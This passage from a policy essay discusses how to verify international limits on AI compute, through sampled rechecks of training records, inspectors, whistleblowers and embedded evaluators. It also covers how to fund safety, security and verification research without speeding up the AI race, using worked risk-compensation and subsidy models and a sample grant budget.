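The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records, so inspectors need to repeat only a small share of a large data centre's work. For example, a 90-day training run has 129,600 minutes, so checking 299 one-minute stretches repeats only 0.23 percent of it. A trusted cluster with a hundredth of the operator's computing power could rerun those stretches in about 21 days.

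The calculation assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, inspectors need 598 checks to find a 1 percent share. Identical computations on AI chips can give slightly different results, so inspectors have to accept small differences, and an operator may be able to use these to hide something. Researchers have also found ways to fake records of training runs that never took place, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open problem.

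A more basic limitation is that random checks can't find unrecorded work. An operator could truthfully declare 99 percent of its computing, leave out the rest, and still pass every check. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that would leave 1,000 chips for secret work. Inspectors therefore need the gateway, current sensors or another method to show that the records are complete. They can also look for declared work that runs suspiciously slowly. If chips that could reach 40 percent of their top speed appear to reach only 25 percent, the operator may be using more than a third of their working capacity for something else.

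Part of this method already works. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who want to check a cloud company's work. It divides a model into blocks of layers and records what passes between them, so secure hardware can repeat one block instead of the whole computation. A state with much more to hide than a cloud company would try harder to fool the system.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

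Human inspectors can check things that devices can't, and governments can send inspectors before verification technology is ready. Inspectors could follow a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction, count the chips in a data centre, and look for unapproved cables. An operator might move chips between visits, but seals and tamper-evident cameras would make this harder. The main constraint is staff. According to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, the United States has one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

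Whistleblowers could reveal a secret project that no inspector knows about. If 200 people work on such a project and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent. A government would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the true figure could be far lower. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but of uncertain effectiveness. Such programmes would need a confidential way to contact inspectors abroad and protection for whistleblowers, perhaps including asylum for them and their families.

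#### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

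These evaluators can ask staff questions and examine how a company uses its unreleased models, which is very hard to learn from sensors. But in both cases the company being examined can influence what its rivals read. A competitor can't tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or evidence of a broken promise. One remedy would be for evaluators to state whether the redactions change their conclusions. Another would be to agree in advance on a few findings that the company can't remove, such as whether it stayed within a stated limit on training.

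The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would give the US government some of this information directly. Fist and colleagues explain that developers would have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

### Objections to verification

Secret data centres are the most serious problem for an agreement between states. Large ones use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide from satellites, but a state could spread its chips over many smaller sites. Smugglers also seem to have moved a significant number of chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If each chip costs $30,000,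 $1 billion buys about 33,000. Tracking new chips from the factory would stop the hidden stock from growing, but only intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers can find chips already missing.

If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, a forbidden training run that takes 10,000 chips today will take 1,250 in two years. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't keep an ability out of reach forever. They want verification to cover the most advanced models, so that defenders learn about new abilities before everyone has them. Lowering the limit over time would gain a few more years, but inspectors would have to watch more and more small data centres.

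Monitoring devices could also help spies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give attackers a new way into chips. Any added software carries some risk, but a location check needs little more than a signed reply to a signal. Checking what a chip is doing is much more sensitive. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard, where computers examine the secret data and release only the result. A result of just "pass" or "fail" can't reveal much. But states would have to trust the data centre with some of their most valuable secrets, and nobody has built one that could withstand the best intelligence services.

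Critics also fear that governments will use the hardware for control. The Chip Security Act explicitly does not require kill switches or limits on where a chip can work, a point that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* stresses in reply to Nvidia. However, Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require an advanced chip to confirm that it has a licence before connecting. A government that issued such licences could switch off a foreign hospital's computers in a trade dispute. Requiring several countries to approve any shutdown would reduce this danger, as would letting inspectors see licences but not refuse them.

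One country's rules may also drive customers to other suppliers. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as free of tracking. This is a good argument against intrusive checks that only the United States requires. An agreement with China would also have to cover Chinese chips, which would remove most of that advantage.

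### The research still needed

Devices outside the chip could be ready much sooner than new features inside it. The table lists the main obstacles alongside estimates from Harack and colleagues and from Cankaya and colleagues.

| Work | Expected time or cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of the network gateway | A small team for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts | It has to handle millions of messages a second |
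| Monitoring devices outside the chip, ready to install | Perhaps only several months of focused effort | Both sides have to be able to vet them |
| New security features inside AI chips | Several years before enough chips have them | Manufacturers guard their designs, and flaws are hard to repair |
| Verification of rules for data centres | A few years of intense work | It needs the devices, secure facilities and political support |

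The estimates in months in the second row are optimistic because they leave out the time suspicious governments would take to agree on a design. But early prototypes are cheap. Five engineers at $300,000 a year each could work on the gateway for six months for $750,000. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips for re-running samples would cost about $30 million at $30,000 a chip, excluding the building, electricity and guards.

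Skilled people may be harder to find than money. Twenty teams of five engineers would cost $30 million a year in salaries and require 100 people, but Chaver counted only 20 to 30 working on verification. Some new staff could come from chip design, network engineering and nuclear inspection.

Prototypes also need to be tested by people trying to defeat them. Kimpson's current sensor looked almost perfect until someone tampered with its setup, and other devices probably have similar weaknesses. Baker and colleagues found that technology companies rarely offer more than $100,000 for finding even a critical hardware flaw. A state that wanted to cheat on an AI agreement could pay far more, so prizes for breaking verification devices should probably be larger. Harack and colleagues recommend holding repeated contests to break the devices, which would also let researchers test their repairs.

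## Designing the funding so that it does not speed up the race

Some well-meant spending could speed up AI development, although a prize for breaking verification devices is unlikely to. Research might make a dangerous system just safe enough to use, or a careful developer might spend a subsidy on overtaking its rival. A funder can foresee most of these effects and reduce them through its choice of projects, recipients and conditions.

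### When safer technology encourages bolder use

People sometimes take more risks once an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) applies the idea to states racing for a dangerous technology. If the states aren't yet using the riskiest version, making that version safer reduces the overall danger by less than expected. It can even increase the danger, because a state may start using the riskiest version.

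Suppose a state can deploy a cautious AI system or a powerful one. The cautious system has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster and otherwise gives the state a 50 percent chance of beating its rival. The powerful system has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster and otherwise gives the state an 80 percent chance of winning. The harm to the state is 1 from a disaster and 0.3 from losing to its rival.

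The expected loss from the cautious system is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.167. For the powerful system it is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.201, so the state chooses the cautious system. If researchers then cut the powerful system's risk to 10 percent, its expected loss falls to 0.154 and the state switches to it. The research therefore raises the chance of disaster from 2 to 10 percent, even though it made the powerful system safer.

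| Cost of losing to the rival | Risk of the powerful system | System the state uses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% | Cautious | 2% |
| 0.3 | 10% | Powerful | 10% |
| 0.8 | 15% | Powerful | 15% |
| 0.8 | 10% | Powerful | 10% |

Between bitter rivals, for whom losing is a harm of 0.8, the same research helps because the state was going to use the powerful system anyway. So before paying for a safeguard, a funder should find out whether developers are holding back a system because they lack that safeguard. AI companies already use some of their strongest unreleased models internally, so safeguards for that use are more likely to reduce risk than to encourage it.

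Where developers are holding back, the funder could pay to improve the cautious system instead. If research raised that system's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, its expected cost would fall to 0.138, and the state would keep using it even if the powerful system's risk fell to 10 percent. In practice, this could mean helping a narrow or less capable model do most of a job that would otherwise need a frontier model.

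When everyone is already racing, as in Gan's model, risk compensation usually cancels only part of the benefit of safety research. If safety research became twice as productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 44 percent even if the companies sped up as much as they could.

### Subsidising one careful developer

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) tests whether it is sensible to help a developer win if it is more careful than its rivals. In its model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, and a disaster harms them all. The researchers solved the model by computer for many sets of values, so their results are patterns they observed, not mathematical proofs.

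The effect of cheaper computing power on safety depends largely on how hard it is to make a more capable system safe. Suppose 1 percent more computing power for safety raises the odds of avoiding a disaster by α percent, and 1 percent more for performance raises performance by β percent. Each 1 percent of extra performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by θ percent. If the developers are identical and all pay the same price, cheaper computing power makes the outcome less safe whenever θ is greater than α/β.

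A discount for only one developer has a less predictable effect. For a simple case, let α and β be 1 and θ be 3, and let a developer's odds of causing no disaster be 20 × its safety computing ÷ the cube of its performance computing. Winning is worth 1, a disaster costs each developer 1, and a unit of computing power normally costs 1. Solving the equations of Jensen and colleagues for two developers that differ only in the price they pay gives these results:

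| Price the subsidised developer pays | Its chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | 50% | 2.8% |
| Half price | 62% | 3.2% |
| 10 percent of full price | 81% | 2.8% |
| 1 percent of full price | 93% | 1.3% |

At half price, the subsidised developer buys 2.8 times as much safety computing as before. But it also buys 55 percent more performance computing, and would need 3.7 times as much safety computing to stay equally safe. At 1 percent of the price, its rival nearly gives up, cutting performance computing by more than two-thirds. The subsidised developer can then afford over 90 times as much safety computing as before the subsidy.

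Jensen and colleagues similarly found that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes the outcome as safe as the funder likes, while a small one can make it less safe. The result for large subsidies assumes that the developer mainly wants to beat its rivals. If the developer also wants advanced AI sooner for its own sake, it may spend the subsidy on speed even after the rivals have given up.

Which developer is safer to subsidise also depends on why one is more careful than the other. One may believe that safety is harder to achieve than its rival thinks. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the two disagree strongly, subsidising the more worried developer is safer than subsidising its rival. If they disagree only a little, the subsidy often reduces safety. Alternatively, one developer may expect a disaster to harm it more. It is then often safer to subsidise the less worried rival,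 because that rival would cut more corners if it fell behind than the worried developer would.

A philanthropist can't buy any frontier company a 99 percent discount on computing power, and a government that did so would be choosing who controls the technology. Small general subsidies are therefore a poor way to help a careful company. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the number of firms. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because each then has room to work on both speed and safety.

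A grant restricted to safety work can still end up paying for capability research, because a company can easily move its own money around. For example, a developer that had planned to spend $10 million on a safeguard can use a $4 million grant to cover part of it, then spend the $4 million it saved on training a stronger model. Funders can mostly avoid this problem by paying outsiders to build something every developer can use.

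Funders could also reward developers after they have been careful. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models careful developers that can give up some of their own speed to help others that take precautions or to slow down those that don't. Rewards can make development both faster and safer in this model, while punishment can slow useful work too. A funder that wants more time for safety research may not welcome the extra speed, so it would do better to reward careful developers with a public contract for safety testing, for example, rather than computing power.

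### Safety results that make AI more capable

Some safety research helps developers build stronger models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can improve both safety and performance. Testing can have the same effect. Evaluators look for instructions that bring out a model's best performance, so that they don't underestimate its dangers. One such instruction, "think step by step", improved results on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their products.

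But a gain in performance isn't always a bad sign. If a safeguard improves only the products that use it, developers have a commercial reason to adopt it. Jensen and colleagues give the example of driverless cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. It therefore matters whether the research also improves models without the safeguard.

There is some theoretical support for spending money to find out whether safety research also advances capability. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that has to divide a company's computing power before it knows how safety research works. The paper compares 13 possibilities. In one main case, not knowing whether safety research also advances capability could leave the probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Learning this in advance would remove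 the whole increase, while learning only whether safety research was unproductive would remove none of it.

In that model, though, capability gains help, because they reduce delay and leave the regulator room for more safety work. The model has no rivals that could respond by speeding up. A funder worried about racing would want the same measurement for the opposite reason, to keep such gains out of the race.

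Company labels are a weak substitute for measuring the effect. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety, but Gan notes that the figure relied on best-effort labels for a single week.

### Secrecy, concentrated power and frightened rivals

When a company divides its research into compartments, spies have a harder time learning its methods, but fewer employees can see that a project has become dangerous. Secrecy can also help a small group keep control of a powerful system. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, warns that a project to build superintelligence might concentrate power enough to destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect, even if its builders kept control of the AI.

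These are reasons to attach conditions to security grants, not to leave models unprotected. Before paying to protect a company's training methods, a funder could require the company to let outside evaluators publish what they learn about the risks. It could also require the company to give staff on secret projects a confidential way to report dangers to someone outside the company. Neither condition would require the company to reveal how it trains its models.

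Katzke and Futerman also argue that a secure lead can provoke an attack if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The AI would also have to improve extremely fast for the advantage to be decisive, and that is when its builders are most likely to lose control. The belief in a decisive advantage, which makes racing look necessary, therefore also implies that racing is very dangerous.

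The argument is weaker if the advantage would be modest or temporary, but then there is also less reason to race. Even if the danger is real, leaving models easy to steal in order to reassure a rival would be a mistake, because criminals could steal them too.

Much security work doesn't risk speeding up the race. Protection against criminals, at SL3, gives a foreign government little new to fear. SL5 carries more risk because it would hide a project from intelligence services that might otherwise find out it was less threatening than it looked. A funder that pays for SL5 research should therefore also pay for ways to show a rival that a protected data centre is not doing the work the rival fears. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the underlying problem as one of trust, in which both states would prefer restraint if each could count on the other to hold back too.

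### Who should pay

Companies have good reason to pay for security that protects their own products and secrets. They are much less likely to pay for tools that mainly help a competitor, or for research that might show their safeguards don't work. A company that pays its own evaluator can also choose a friendly one. A common fund would reduce this problem if every developer contributed and an independent board chose the evaluators.

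A company that agrees to do more safety research as its share of a joint project has to take the computing power from customers or from capability research. In Gan's main case, once capability research uses more than 64 percent of the company's computing power, customers lose less for the same reduction in risk if the company takes it from that research. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. That figure also includes free users and internal work, so the research share could be below 64 percent. Still, a funder negotiating with such a company has a good argument for asking it to cut capability research, which would also slow the company down.

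Early safety work is worth more than later work because what researchers learn protects every later stage. In Gan's model, a company adds safety computing that reduces the services customers receive during the takeoff period by about 11.5 percent. If the company adds the same share of safety computing throughout, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it does more of the safety work early, the probability falls to 51 percent with the same reduction in services. A funder with a fixed budget should likewise hesitate to spread it evenly over ten years.

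Governments can pay for secure buildings, large test sites and work that needs classified information. They are less likely to fund research that might embarrass their own AI programme, and may find it politically hard to pay for work with a rival's scientists. They could also develop AI themselves. UChicago News reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a public project that put safety before speed could lead private competitors to be more careful too. But officials might abandon that caution if a rival got close, and foreign governments might not believe the project was cautious.

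Philanthropists can support politically awkward work, such as independent tests of a powerful company or meetings between American and Chinese engineers. They can also act before a problem becomes a public priority. But they can't supply military secrets, pay for a national network of data centres, or compel anyone to adopt the results of the work they fund. Their money probably does the most good when spent on prototypes, independent tests and the early stages of standards, if a company or government has a reason to take over later.

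### Which funding instrument to use

The sums on offer differ by orders of magnitude, and so does the work they can support.

| Instrument | Example or likely cost | Suitable work | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grants | The UK's Challenge Fund: £50,000 to £200,000 each, from £5 million | Testing one idea | Nobody turns a good result into a tool |
| Standing call | The nonprofit Foresight Institute: $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year | New problems that can't wait for a yearly deadline | Many unrelated projects |
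| Non-profit engineering team | About $1.5 million a year for five engineers at $300,000 each | Building and maintaining a shared tool | The team starts to depend on one company for access |
| Prize | Enough to compete with what an attacker would pay | Finding flaws in a finished device | Researchers race each other and keep secrets |
| Joint public-private investment | Millions to billions | Test sites and secure hardware | Large companies write rules that suit themselves |

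The UK's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, accepts applications from eligible universities and non-profit organisations in any country. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, applicants first send an expression of interest and hear back within two to four weeks. Those who pass typically spend two weeks on a full application, with help from one of the Institute's researchers, and get a decision within another four weeks. The process should take about ten weeks, compared with a best case of around five months at one American philanthropy.

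The fund asks for research that wouldn't happen without its money, which is a good rule when a grant might otherwise free up a company's budget. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on agreed milestones. That protects the taxpayer, but a new non-profit may not have enough savings to pay its staff while it waits. In exceptional cases, the AI Security Institute can make one payment in advance.

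£5 million would pay for 25 projects at the full £200,000 each. Each grant could support about one experienced engineer for a year, which is enough to find out whether an idea works but not to keep a security tool running after the researcher leaves. A funder that starts with small grants should reserve money for the few results that need an engineering team, because otherwise its best projects will stop just when they become useful.

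A prize that pays only the first team to break a device can add to the race pressure it is meant to reduce, because every team has a reason to hurry and hide what it has learned. It is better to pay for each new flaw, with more for serious flaws and extra for a repair. A prize is also a poor way to fund work whose success nobody can check, such as making an AI company more honest.

Joint investment can pay for things that no company would build alone. ARIA's £20 million call for provably secure software is entirely publicly funded, while the Institute for Progress's proposed verification consortium would combine government and company money. Such projects may raise competition-law questions when rival companies meet. Gan explains that US authorities judge qualifying research ventures and standards work case by case, and that agreeing on safety standards is different from agreeing on prices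 or output. The funder should have a lawyer attend the meetings and publish the resulting standard so that smaller developers can use it too.

### Research that rivals can share

States have shared safety technology with their enemies before. Bucknall and colleagues describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information, and the United States was safer if Soviet weapons couldn't go off by accident. The two countries later worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests.

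Bucknall and colleagues ask whether joint work between rivals would advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival more than oneself, reveal other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage. A funder can use the same questions to choose which AI research to share. They conclude that verification and shared protocols are easier to work on together than infrastructure or evaluations. They ranked these areas by risk and didn't compare the benefits, so the ranking doesn't show which work is the best value for money.

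| Area | Work that rivals could probably share | Work to keep separate |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm a stated amount of computing | Details of a country's chips and data-centre security |
| Protocols | Common definitions of AI incidents; methods for proving that model weights are protected | A company's actual defences |
| Infrastructure | Open software for running tests | A large computing cluster that either side could use for dangerous work |
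| Evaluations | Ways to make test results more reliable | Methods that bring out a model's hacking abilities |

A rival could hide a flaw in a jointly built verification device and later use it to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying people who find flaws. Each country could also build its own version from the same published design. The Open Skies Treaty is a useful model for limiting what inspectors learn. It let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

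Protocols reveal less, since they mostly record what both sides already know. But countries and companies sometimes use standards to give their own industries an advantage, so a joint standard should specify what a safe result looks like and let each side choose its own equipment.

Cooperation between American and Chinese researchers is already common. China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the leading source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. Official cooperation is much more limited. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, the Institute for Progress proposed joint work on risk guidelines and verification, which is close to what Bucknall and colleagues consider safest.

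A philanthropic funder could begin by funding engineers from both countries to attack the same device, one with a small, published design. It would need legal advice first, because US export controls cover some encryption software, and universities have to check their partners against sanctions lists. Starting with a public design would let both governments see what their researchers were sharing.

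States could also share research in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which a technological leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. Both sides keep the bargain because it is in their interest, so no outside authority has to enforce it. But if leadership is very valuable, the bargain works only when the laggard is neither too close to the leader nor too far behind. A funder could prepare for such a trade by supporting discoveries that both sides want and that do little to advance frontier AI, for example in medicine.

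### A sample grant, from problem to standard

There is no common standard for checking AI chips' security features. If a cloud company says that it keeps its customers' model weights encrypted, an outsider may have to trust the company or learn a different system for each make of chip. To fix this, for example, a grant could pay a non-profit team to write a common test, build free software for it, and get companies to use it.

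The budget assumes each staff member costs $300,000 a year. Five people work on the project for the first 14 months and three for the last ten. The rest pays for hardware, an independent team of attackers, and trials at companies.

| Months | Work | Cost | Condition for the next payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | List what an inspector needs to confirm, and compare chips from two manufacturers | $500,000 | Two organisations that could adopt the test agree in writing to try it |
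| 5–10 | Build software that checks both makes of chip | $900,000 | It correctly reports the protection settings and loaded software on both |
| 11–14 | Have the outside team try to make an unprotected chip pass | $900,000 | The developers can repair the flaws, or state clearly which attacks the test can't stop |
| 15–24 | Make repairs, repeat the attacks, run trials at two companies, and submit the test to a standards body | $900,000 | None; the funder decides whether to pay for maintenance |

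The total is $3.2 million, but the funder risks only $500,000 before it knows whether anyone wants the result. The funder should pay for the first four months in advance, since the team costs $125,000 a month and may have no savings. After that, it can pay at the start of each stage, once the team has met the previous condition.

To check whether the project also speeds up AI development, an independent engineer would measure how much training a chip can do with its protection on and off, both before and after the project. Suppose the chip initially does 90 units an hour with protection and 100 without. If the figures afterwards are 96 and 100, the project has only reduced the slowdown caused by protection. If they are 96 and 104, it has also helped developers who don't use the protection. In that case, the funder should ask the team to leave the general improvement out of the public release,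 unless the standard can't work without it.

The funder also needs to know whether the test would affect racing. Before the test, someone trusted by two rival developers could ask each of them separately what it would need to see before agreeing to delay a training run. Afterward, the same person could show them the software's reports and ask whether they would now agree to a delay. If neither would change its plans, the standard may still protect against theft, but the funder shouldn't count it as a way to ease the race.

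Companies may not follow a published standard without outside pressure, as with Nvidia's location tool, so the team should look early for an organization that can insist on the test. That could be a government buying cloud services, an insurer, or an AI company choosing where to store its model weights. The project succeeds when a contract or regulation requires the test and an independent group maintains it.

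Some discoveries should stop the money before then:

- **No user.** By month four, nobody who could adopt the test has agreed to try it.
- **One winner.** The software works on only one manufacturer's chips, so the standard would mainly help that company sell more of them.
- **A false pass that software can't fix.** The attackers make an unprotected chip look safe, and preventing it would require a new chip.
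- **A veto.** A company allows the trial only if it can suppress a failed result.
- **Replaced spending.** A participating company cuts its own security budget because the grant now pays for the work.
- **Too much information.** The reports reveal details of a model or its training that a rival could use, and the team can't remove them without making the test useless.

If Chinese engineers join the project, they can work on the published test and attack the software from the start. The funder should have the team report any flaw in a particular chip to its manufacturer first, and publish the details only after a repair is available. Each side can then build its own copy of the software, run it on the same set of chips, and compare results with the other.
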